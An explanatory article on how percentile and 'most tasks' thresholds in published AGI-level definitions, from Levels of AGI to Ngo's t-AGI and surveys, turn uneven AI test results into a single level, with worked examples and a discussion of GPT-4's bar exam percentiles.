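# Percentile and "most tasks" thresholds in definitions of AGI levels

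## How a double threshold turns many test results into one level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. Researchers often describe progress toward AGI by sorting systems into levels. In several of these schemes, a level sets both the percentage of people a system must outperform and the share of tasks on which it must do so. One such requirement is "at least as good as the median adult on most cognitive tasks." The best-known of these schemes, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), uses "depth" for how well a system does a task compared with people and "breadth" for the range of tasks it does that well.

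A level is a single label, but the system it describes has many abilities, which are rarely all equally strong. A model may translate well, prove theorems very well and miss an obvious gap in a picture. Someone has to choose a rule for turning the many test results into one label, and two sensible rules can produce different labels from the same results.

### Percentiles and profiles

A percentile shows where one score ranks within a group. The University of Minnesota's *Glossary* of testing terms defines a student's percentile rank within an age group as the percentage of students of that age who scored lower. For an AI system, a result at the 92nd percentile means that the system outscored 92 percent of the people in a comparison group, called the reference population. A percentile means little without its reference population, because an essay at the 90th percentile among all adults might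 rank at the 30th among professional writers.

A percentile also differs from a percentage of correct answers. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) converts scores to percentiles for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 22.8 points. That is (64.2 − 41) / 22.8 = 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, or roughly the 16th percentile, assuming human scores follow a bell curve. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the same model scored 13.2, while human experts averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the average, or about the top 3% of experts.

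Equal steps in score are not equal steps in percentile. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in AI models' results on most subtests of the WAIS-IV, a widely used intelligence test for adults. The subtests have an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so a score of 10 is at the 50th percentile, 13 at the 84th, 16 at the 98th and 19 at about the 99.9th. Near the top of the scale, a large difference in ability can amount to only a couple of percentile points.

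When scores are tied, the percentile depends on how we count the ties. Suppose 30 out of 100 people get full marks on an easy test, and the system does too. The system is at the 70th percentile if we count only the people who scored lower, the 85th if we also count half of those who tied with it (a common variant), and the 100th if we count all of them. Under the first two methods, a system with a perfect score misses a 90th percentile requirement because the test is too easy to separate the people at the top.

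A system's profile is the list of its results, one for each task or ability tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The system and a large sample of adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the profile would show the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each ability.

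Each of the ten abilities in such a profile covers several tasks, and the evaluator has to combine the results into one score before computing a percentile. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation as the easiest method and a statistical model of the system's ability as a more robust one. Some averaging may therefore happen before anyone applies a rule to the profile.

### Two cut-offs and three rules

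A double threshold has two cut scores, the educational testers' term for points on a scale that separate one verdict from another. The depth cut-off, p, is the percentile among people that a system must reach to pass a task. The breadth cut-off, q, is the share of tasks it must pass to earn the level, out of a full set called the task universe. If the task universe has ten tasks, with p = 50 and q = 80%, the system must reach the 50th percentile on at least eight of them.

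Nothing in nature fixes the value of p or q. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that every method of setting a cut score for school examinations needs human judgement, and that equally competent judges will settle on different numbers. There is no reason to expect p and q to be exceptions.

A system tested on n tasks has percentile results x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Three common rules turn these results into a verdict.

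- Counting rule: the system earns the level when it passes at least a share q of the tasks. In notation, (number of tasks with xᵢ ≥ p) / n ≥ q.
- Mean rule: the system earns the level when its average result is high enough, so that strengths offset weaknesses. In notation, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n ≥ p.
- Minimum rule: the system earns the level only when it passes every task, so that the weakest result decides. In notation, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≥ p.

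In the mean rule, p is a required average rather than a pass mark for each task. All three rules use the same p, which makes them easy to compare. The minimum rule is the counting rule with q at 100%. Because the rules use ≥, a result exactly on the cut-off passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested, scored at exactly the 50th percentile on a subtest about balancing weights. It passes that subtest if the requirement is "at least the median" and fails if it is "above the median".

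All three rules are also used outside AI. Zieky and Perie describe a test with a cut score of 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra. A student scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra. Under conjunctive scoring, which works like the minimum rule, students must pass each part separately, so this student fails on geometry. Under compensatory scoring, which works like the mean rule, a high score can make up for a low one, so the six extra points in algebra offset the six missing in geometry and the student passes. eCampusOntario's *A Practical Approach to Setting Cut-off Scores* gives a hiring example of the counting rule, in which candidates qualify because they scored at least a four on three criteria.

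The right rule depends on what the result is for. Zieky and Perie think compensation makes sense in many academic subjects, because people are not equally good at everything and a strength often makes up for a weakness. They think it makes no sense for learners of English, because excellent reading does not make up for being unable to speak. They also point out that requiring a pass in every part lets the least reliable part score control the outcome, whereas a total score is more stable because it draws on more questions.

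The same disagreement applies to AI. Anyone asking whether a system can take over a job with many connected steps has reason to worry about its weakest ability. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one of their ten abilities to fail at some things most people can do. Counting the tasks a system can do makes sense for estimating how much of a varied workload it could take on, with people doing the rest.

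### A worked example with five tasks

A system might score at the 95th, 92nd, 60th, 55th and 10th percentiles on five tasks. Its mean percentile would be 62.4 and its minimum 10. It would pass four of the five tasks (80%) at p = 50 and two (40%) at p = 90.

The counting rule needs a value for q to give a result. The table uses 60%, or three tasks out of five, as one possible reading of "most".

| Rule | Result for this system | Level at p = 50 | Level at p = 90 |
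|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule (q = 60%) | 80% of tasks pass at p = 50, 40% at p = 90 | Earned | Not earned |
| Mean rule | Average of 62.4 | Earned | Not earned |
| Minimum rule | Weakest result of 10 | Not earned | Not earned |

At p = 90 the system misses the level under every rule. At p = 50 it earns the level by counting and by averaging, but misses it under the minimum rule because of a single task. That is the only disagreement in the table, but small changes to p or q produce others. If q is raised to 90%, the system no longer earns the level by counting at p = 50, since four tasks out of five is only 80%. If p is 62 and q is back at 60%, the system earns the level by averaging, with an average of 62.4, but not by counting, since only two of the five tasks reach 62.

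The example can also be run backwards, by fixing q and finding the highest p at which the system would still earn the level by counting passed tasks. If it must pass all five tasks, the highest p is 10. For four tasks it is 55, for three it is 60, for two it is 92 and for one it is 95. The largest increases come from excusing one failure, which raises p from 10 to 55, and from lowering the requirement from three tasks to two, which raises it from 60 to 92. The same five results can therefore support both "performs at the 92nd percentile" and "performs at the 10th", depending on how many tasks the statement covers, so a percentile conveys little without that number.

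### Why uneven systems make the choice matter

A second system has results of 64, 63, 62, 62 and 61, so its mean is also 62.4. It earns the level under all three rules at p = 50 and under none at p = 90. The three rules can disagree only when p is above a system's weakest result and no higher than its strongest. That range is 61 to 64 for this even profile. For the uneven profile it is 10 to 95, which includes almost any cut-off a designer would seriously consider.

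Real AI profiles have looked much more like the uneven one. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on eleven WAIS-IV subtests. The model scored at the 95th percentile or higher on all seven subtests of verbal comprehension and working memory, and above the 99.9th on five of them. It scored at the 9th percentile or lower on the four that test reasoning about pictures and shapes, and at the 0.1st on two of them.

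The three rules give different results for that profile. Seven passes out of eleven is 64%, so with q = 60% GPT-4o earns the level under the counting rule at p = 50. It also does so at p = 90, because it passes each of those seven subtests by a wide margin. Its average percentile is coincidentally also about 64, which is enough at p = 50 but far too low at p = 90. Under the minimum rule, it fails at any cut-off above 0.1. If "most" meant two thirds instead of 60%, the model would need eight passes and would fail under the counting rule too. A reader could truthfully report that GPT-4o outperformed 90% of people on most of the test, that it was somewhat better than the median on average, or that it was near the bottom of the human range.

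Those models are now old, and newer ones have improved on some of their weaknesses. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote a harder test of their own and ran six successive Gemini models on it. From the earliest model to the latest, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 97.4% on algebra problems posed as pictures and from 28.9% to 80.0% on completing visual patterns. Accuracy on spotting what is missing from an image improved less, from 53.1% to 79.6%. The latest model scored 100% on all four working-memory subtests. These scores are percentages of correct answers, not human percentiles, so nobody can apply a depth cut-off to them. The perfect scores also can't show how far the model's strongest abilities stand above its others.

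Morris, Altman and colleagues found the same narrowing in their two-task illustration. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the visual puzzles, somewhat above the human average, and 14.25 in the mathematics competition. At p = 50 it passes both tasks and the three rules give the same result, unlike for its predecessor. At p = 90 it passes only mathematics. Two tasks are far too few to judge the model as a whole, and Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the numbers as a demonstration of their method.

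Broader surveys from the summer of 2026 still describe uneven systems. Margondai, Rader and Rader (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that AI has passed expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks, while people remain clearly better at working reliably for long stretches, solving truly new problems and acting in the physical world. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest, and planning, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects were among the weakest.

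In that study, abilities ranked in largely the same order across systems, even though overall levels differed. If competing systems have the same weak abilities, they will tend to reach or miss a level together. Under a strict rule, one shared weakness could keep a whole generation of models below a level, and a more lenient q could move them all up at once without any change in the models.

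## What the published definitions require

Whether a weakness shared by a generation of models keeps them below an AGI level depends on how the level is worded. To apply any of the best-known definitions, a reader needs to know how well a system must perform on a task, on what share of tasks it must perform that well, which people it is compared with, and which tasks count. Several of the definitions look precise because they name percentiles, but most omit either the required performance or the required share of tasks, and some omit both.

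### The performance levels in *Levels of AGI*

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues released *Levels of AGI* in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025. They started from nine earlier accounts of AGI. One came from co-author Shane Legg, who had described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They object that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Their own levels specify the people much more fully than the tasks.

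| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
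| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". The revision renamed it "Exceptional", a term that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had used in their April 2025 safety paper. The ratings of general systems did not change. They reflect the models of September 2023, so the empty cells in the last column do not show how current models would rate.

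The percentiles at Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 has no percentile and compares the system with an unskilled person. Level 5 refers to humans in general, but widening the group makes little difference because the people who are hardest to beat at a task are nearly always skilled at it.

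The wording also becomes stricter at the top. A system at exactly the 99th percentile reaches Level 4, but one that ties with the best person in the world misses Level 5, which requires outperforming everyone. Level 5 may also cover more tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals. No person can do either, so a system that could would outperform everyone by default.

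One of the paper's ratings doesn't follow the skilled-adults clause. The paper puts DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, at Expert level because its pictures are better than most people can draw. That only requires passing the 50th percentile of everyone, which is far below the 90th percentile of people who can draw. The paper describes its placement of examples as approximate, and this one shows how easily the comparison group can change from skilled adults to everyone.

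The last two columns of the table separate narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, so Stockfish, a chess program, can be superhuman without being close to AGI. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general in this scheme, but a system doesn't need it to count as general.

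No numerical threshold separates the two columns. A system that does only thirty kinds of office work could reasonably go in either, because its tasks are clearly scoped but also fairly wide-ranging. Generality is yes-or-no here, though later proposals grade it in steps.

### Three breadth rules in the same paper

Depth has a number at every level from 2 upwards. Breadth has only words, and they differ from one passage to the next.

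Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues define their levels by minimum performance over "most tasks". A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them. They judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore rated them Emerging AGI. In ordinary English "most" means more than half, so q would be anything above 50%.

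A later passage about testing, however, suggests that a system passing "the majority" of a large hypothetical benchmark can count as having the level for practical purposes. In the next sentence, the authors hesitate to name a share. They mention 90% as an example of what a rule might look like, and they expect the right figure to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. A q of 51% satisfies "the majority" but is plainly too low for "very high".

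The same passage contains a test that doesn't specify a share of tasks. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, someone only has to find "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Read literally, this applies the minimum rule to everything people can typically do, so failing a couple of ordinary tasks would disqualify a system from that level, however many other tasks it passes.

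These three rules differ, and a system can meet either of the two stricter ones without meeting the other. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, of which 120 are things people can typically do and 80 are specialist work. One system passes all 120 ordinary tasks and 10 specialist ones, or 65% of the total. It has passed most tasks, and nobody can find an ordinary task it fails, but it is far below 90%. Another system passes 190 tasks, or 95%, and its ten failures are all ordinary tasks, such as reading a clock face. It exceeds 90%, but those failures are counterexamples that disqualify it under the rule about ordinary tasks.

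Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues write that once a system has passed the majority of the benchmark, any failures the testers have missed will be too specialised or atypical to matter in practice. On a charitable reading, this suggests they had in mind a system that can do all ordinary tasks and nearly all others, but they never state that rule. They list as unsettled which tasks make up the set, whether some should be compulsory, and what proportion a system must master. They call the proportion an open research question, and the 2025 revision left it open.

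The share of tasks a system passes would also change as tasks were added. Since nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, the paper calls for a "living benchmark" with a procedure for adding new ones. Suppose a system passes 90 tasks out of 100, then testers looking for weak spots add 20 more and it passes six of them. Its share drops from 90% to 80% although the system hasn't changed. It would lose its level if q were 90%, but keep it if q were "most".

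### From "most tasks" to a "floor"

In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers returned to the subject in two papers, which use different language about breadth than *Levels of AGI* does. Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on all three.

In January, Morris, Altman and colleagues described each AGI level as a floor of capability with spikes rising above it, and said that the floor determines a system's level. They also describe AGI as a general intelligence floor "across all skills". This sounds like the minimum rule, since a floor beneath every skill can be no higher than the weakest one.

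Their usage isn't consistent enough to settle what "floor" means. Elsewhere they describe a floor that coexists with "lagging valleys of lower performance", so that floor cannot be the lowest point. They provide a formula for how uneven a system is, but none for the floor. In their two-task illustration with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weaker result, on visual puzzles, is at about the 16th percentile. The mean of the two results is 0.49 standard deviations above average, or roughly the 69th percentile. On those two tasks, the model gets past Emerging if the floor is the mean, which is above the median, but not if it is the weaker result, which is below it.

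The metaphor may also be the only thing that changed. The 2023 paper's requirement, a minimum performance over most tasks, is already a floor under most tasks. The uneven system in the five-task example has a floor of 60 under three tasks but only 10 under all five. Unless a definition states the share of tasks that the floor covers, "floor" is as indefinite as "most". Morris, Altman and colleagues note that the paper gives their own opinion, not official Google DeepMind policy.

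The cognitive framework of March 2026 is more explicit. Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles a system might have across their ten abilities, which they call faculties:

- Below the human median on one or more faculties. The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- Above the median on all ten. It will probably do well in many real situations.
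- At the 99th percentile on all ten. It can match almost anyone in the human sample across the whole range.

The reference population has also changed, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school degree in the United States. Burnell and colleagues chose it because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, and often through schooling. *Levels of AGI* picks a different group of skilled adults for each task, whereas Burnell and colleagues use the same group throughout.

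"All ten" is the minimum rule, with p set to 50 in one profile and 99 in another. Burnell and colleagues also state that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly could not match the generality of human intelligence. This closely resembles the 2023 counterexample test, except that the counterexample is now a whole faculty instead of a single task.

Still, they hold back from several claims that a reader might expect. They don't call any of the profiles AGI, and they don't match them to Competent, Exceptional or any other level. *Levels of AGI* appears in the paper as an earlier step, with no suggestion that the new framework replaces it. The ten faculties are a hypothesis about what general intelligence needs, and they want empirical work on how each one relates to practical performance. Even a system at the 99th percentile throughout would need further scrutiny in their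 view, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability. (Whether a system above the median on all ten has matched half of people is a separate problem, which depends on how one counts people.)

The text puts the top profile at the 99th percentile, but the accompanying illustration shows a system outperforming the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues discuss that stricter standard in a footnote and point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. *Levels of AGI* has the same difficulty at Level 5, where the system must outperform everyone.

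There has been a move towards a minimum rule, at least in the researchers' examples and in what they count as evidence against generality, though nobody has announced it as a change to the levels. The rule is less strict than it sounds. Each faculty score combines many tasks, so the rule penalizes failures concentrated in one faculty more than failures spread across all of them. Suppose each of the ten faculties has twenty tasks, and a system passes a task by reaching the human median. A system that fails six tasks in every faculty passes only 70% of the tasks, but it may still have a combined score above the median on all ten faculties if it does well on the other fourteen tasks in each. A system that passes every task in nine faculties and fails all twenty in the tenth passes 90% of the tasks but misses the "all ten" profile.

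Nobody could apply the framework yet in March 2026 because good tests did not exist for several faculties. When Burnell and colleagues announced it on Google's blog, they opened a competition to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The announcement has no pass rule either. It describes how to compare a system's performance with people's and leaves readers to decide whether the result amounts to AGI.

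### Jobs, professions and economically valuable work

Other definitions count occupations. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage, in which Nilsson suggests measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that AI programs can do. This measure has no cut-off, and the score can rise gradually from zero to one.

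Nilsson did give a vague threshold in the same article, where he argued that real human-level AI would mean that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. Much later, when an interviewer asked him to forecast human-level AI, he rephrased the question as when AI would do around 80% of human jobs as well as or better than people. He thought there was an even chance of that by 2050.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Nilsson revised his requirement. He first required programs to do the jobs, then only to be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear for unrelated reasons, as buggy-whip making did. *Levels of AGI* later adopted the same principle and considers what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

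MIRI also suggested testing for AGI by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence in the United States. Driving a truck is physical work, so this test covers a wider range of tasks than Google DeepMind's definition. The exams also set an absolute standard of competence rather than a percentile. MIRI conceded that the test is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

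Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

Both halves of that sentence caused problems. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was. The phrase is especially awkward for professions. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so a machine that matched one would be useless in an operating theatre. It is more sensible to compare the machine with a typical surgeon, which would put p at about 50 among people in the profession.

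Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most", and whether they were thinking of most professions or of the professions most working people do. For example, if there are 100 professions and the 20 largest employ 70% of all workers, a machine that can do only those 20 can do the jobs of most workers but not most professions.

Respondents to their survey also estimated how soon afterward there would be machines whose intelligence "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This higher threshold changes the depth comparison from a typical human to every human but keeps the breadth at "most". In *Levels of AGI*, the percentile p likewise rises from level to level while the breadth requirement stays the same.

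A later survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), dropped "most". It defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That puts q at 100% and adds a condition on price, which none of the percentile schemes has. A machine could outperform every worker at every task and still not qualify because it costs too much to run. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, whereas the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance by 2040. The stricter wording may explain some of the gap, but the surveys also had different respondents and combined their answers differently.

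The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter may be the most consequential of these, because the company builds such systems. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives no percentile, so "outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker in each line of work, or nearly all of them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues think the definition best fits their Exceptional level, which would put p at 99. That is an interpretation, and a reader who thought the charter required better-than-average work would put it at Competent.

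"Most economically valuable work" is also ambiguous. It could mean most jobs, most working hours or most of what employers pay in wages, and it may or may not include physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues inferred that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but the closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in a sentence published three years earlier. They also objected that some abilities that seem to belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value, and that a system realises economic value only once people use it, which can depend on law and public opinion as much as on ability. "Highly autonomous" is a separate requirement that neither p nor q can express, which is why *Levels of AGI* keeps autonomy on its own scale.

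The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). An AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 90th-percentile threshold matches Google DeepMind's Expert level. A system that performed at the 85th percentile in even one of these occupations would not qualify.

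### Experts with a time limit

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, adds a time limit that the other definitions lack. It defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to beat experts at tasks like answering trivia questions and recognising objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI has to beat them at taking exams, writing short articles and doing much white-collar work, and a 1-month AGI at supervising large projects or founding a startup. Ngo writes that a 1-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything.

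This definition sets both cut-offs at "most", so the percentile p and the share of tasks q are each somewhere above 50%. It measures progress by t, the time limit given to the people, whereas *Levels of AGI* raises only p. The AI has no time limit.

Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy when t is small. Hardly any expert can write a legal opinion in one second, so a slow and mediocre system would beat most experts at most cognitive tasks under that limit. Ngo's examples make clear that he means tasks people can sensibly do in the time available. The set of tasks therefore grows with t, although the one-sentence version omits this.

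Ngo chooses experts as the comparison because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at coding or chess is neither well defined nor very relevant. He doubts that the exact threshold for being an expert matters much. For superhuman systems, he extends the comparison to groups, defining a (t, n)-AGI as one that beats any n people working together for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

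Readers of the post questioned whether tasks of the same length belong together. One argued that summarising an enormous book and doing original engineering research could each take a person about a month, yet AI might manage the summary soon and need new algorithms for the research. Ngo replied that he expected AI to become able to do one-month tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise think, though not all at once. If he is wrong, systems will be able to do some tasks of a given length but not others, and whether they meet the definition will again depend on how many tasks count as "most".

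### The definitions side by side

Every definition in the table below that specifies an exact breadth cut-off sets it at 100%. Those that allow some failures don't specify how many, and Nilsson gave his figure of 80% in an interview years after proposing the test. Where a definition has no percentile, the table uses the nearest equivalent in words.

| Definition | Depth cut-off (p) | Breadth cut-off (q) | Reference population | Task universe |
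|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Able to do the job | None at first, only a running share; later "around 80%" | People who do the job | Jobs people do for pay |
| Müller and Bostrom | A "typical human", so about 50 | "Most" | Unclear: all people or people in the profession | Human professions |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Better and cheaper than human workers | 100% | Human workers | Every task |
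| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Outperform humans", no percentile | "Most" | Humans | Economically valuable work |
| *Levels of AGI*, Levels 2 to 4 | 50, 90 or 99 | "Most"; elsewhere very high but probably below 100% | Adults with the relevant skill | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones |
| *Levels of AGI*, Level 5 | Above 100% of people | As for Levels 2 to 4 | All humans | The same, possibly with tasks no human can do |
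| Ngo's t-AGI | Above 50 ("most" experts) | "Most" | Experts with time t | Cognitive tasks that people can do in time t |
| Burnell and colleagues (example profiles, not levels) | Above 50, or 99 | 100% (all ten) | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Above 90 | 100% | Professionals in each occupation | Mainly non-physical occupations |

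## Which people the percentile refers to

The definitions in the table above compare AI systems with workers, experts, people who have a given skill, or adults who finished secondary school. Changing the group changes the percentile even when the system's answers stay the same. The change can be larger than the gap between two AGI levels.

### One performance, four percentiles

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 finished secondary school. Of those 600, 100 know enough French to translate a contract, and 20 of the 100 translate for a living. The 20 professionals translate better than the other 80, who translate better than everyone else in town. An AI system translates better than exactly 50 of the 100 people with the skill.

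| Comparison group | People in the group | People the system beats | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 950 | 95th |
| Adults who finished secondary school | 600 | 550 | 92nd |
| Adults with the skill | 100 | 50 | 50th |
| Professional translators | 20 | 0 | 0th |

At p = 50 the system passes against every group except the professionals. At p = 90 it passes only against all adults and against those who finished school.

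If a share s of adults has a skill, and all of them beat everyone who lacks it, then someone at percentile P among the skilled is at percentile 100 − s × (100 − P) among all adults. If 10% of adults have the skill, the median skilled adult is at 100 − 0.1 × 50, or the 95th percentile of all adults. That rises to the 99.5th percentile if 1% have the skill and falls to the 55th if 90% do.

Real groups overlap more than this, because some untrained people do well. If 10% of adults are skilled and the median skilled adult beats only 80% of the unskilled, that person's percentile among all adults is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80 = 77. The formula therefore gives the largest gap the two groups can produce.

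### Where skill begins

*Levels of AGI* limits the comparison group to skilled adults but doesn't specify how much skill an adult needs to be included. Its example is English writing, where the criteria are literacy and fluency, and both are matters of degree. Someone who can write a text message but not a letter of complaint could be included or excluded.

Moving that line changes how hard a level is to reach, even though the requirement is still worded as "at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults". In the imaginary town, a Competent system has to translate better than 950 adults if the skilled group is the best 100. If the evaluator also counts people with rusty school French and the group grows to 200, beating 900 is enough. If only the professionals count, the system has to beat 990.

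Who counts as skilled can matter as much as the level itself. Competent allows half of the skilled group to be better than the system, and Expert allows a tenth. Suppose ten people in a town can beat a system. The system is Competent if the skilled group is the town's 20 professionals, but Expert if it is the town's best 100 people. An evaluator could therefore raise the system a whole level by making the group five times larger, without running another test.

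Some tasks have hardly any skilled people. If eight scholars can read a certain ancient script, a system that beats seven of them is at the 87.5th percentile and one that beats all eight is at the 100th. No rank exists in between, so reaching Expert, reaching Exceptional and outperforming everyone are the same achievement. A skilled group needs at least 100 members before anyone can be at the 99th percentile without beating all of them. (How many people an evaluator has to test is a separate problem.)

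If no human can do a task, the skilled group is empty and the percentile is zero divided by zero. A system that can do the task therefore has no rank at Levels 2 to 4, but it is at the 100th percentile of all humans, which is the comparison used at Level 5. The method of Morris, Altman and colleagues has a similar problem because it divides by the spread of human scores. If every human scores zero, the spread is zero and the result is infinite. One of their remedies is to cap every result at, for example, three standard deviations from the average.

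With skills that every adult has, such as recognising a familiar face, the clause makes no difference because skilled adults and all adults are the same people. Level 1 compares the system with an unskilled human, but no adult is unskilled at these tasks. Tied scores are also most of a problem here. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a mild example. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in AP Biology, an exam for American high-school students, but OpenAI listed it at the 85th percentile because 15% of test-takers get that mark. On a task where 95% of adults get everything right, the same method puts a perfect system at the 5th percentile. A test of everyday skills therefore needs to treat matching the median adult as a pass, or no system could reach Competent on it.

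### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a comparison group also involves GPT-4. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. According to the technical report, that score was around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while the older GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th.

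Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which test-takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with when it put the model's score at the 90th percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The figure roughly matches a conversion chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

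Repeaters also make up about 23% of July candidates nationally. Martínez had no chart for first-time candidates alone, so he estimated how their scores were distributed. He assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, doubled the group's published average on the multiple-choice half to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. He then removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 only with people who had qualified.

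| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for those who passed. In Martínez's conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, slightly above GPT-4's 298.

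If the exam counts as a single task, GPT-4 was at the Expert cut-off compared with February candidates and comfortably above the Competent cut-off compared with July candidates or first-timers. Compared with people who passed, it was below the median and so missed Competent. "Adults with the relevant skill" could reasonably mean any of these groups except perhaps February candidates, but for a legal exam it most naturally means qualified lawyers, that is, the people who passed.

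The essays show the largest drop because GPT-4's essay score, 140, was barely above the 135 that Martínez used as the pass mark for each half, so few people who had passed could score lower. This is also his least reliable estimate, because he treated anyone below 135 on one half as having failed the whole exam. He admits that this is implausible, since a strong half can make up for a weak one.

The essay score is also open to doubt because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and reported no training in marking bar exams. Instead, they compared its answers with published examples of good ones. By contrast, when Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, he got almost the same accuracy as the original researchers (75.6% against 75.7%).

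He also found that better prompting could raise the multiple-choice score from about 150 to 164. That moved GPT-4 from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July candidates, and from the 48th to the 82nd among those who passed. The same improvement in score produces a larger percentile gain in a group whose scores are closer together.

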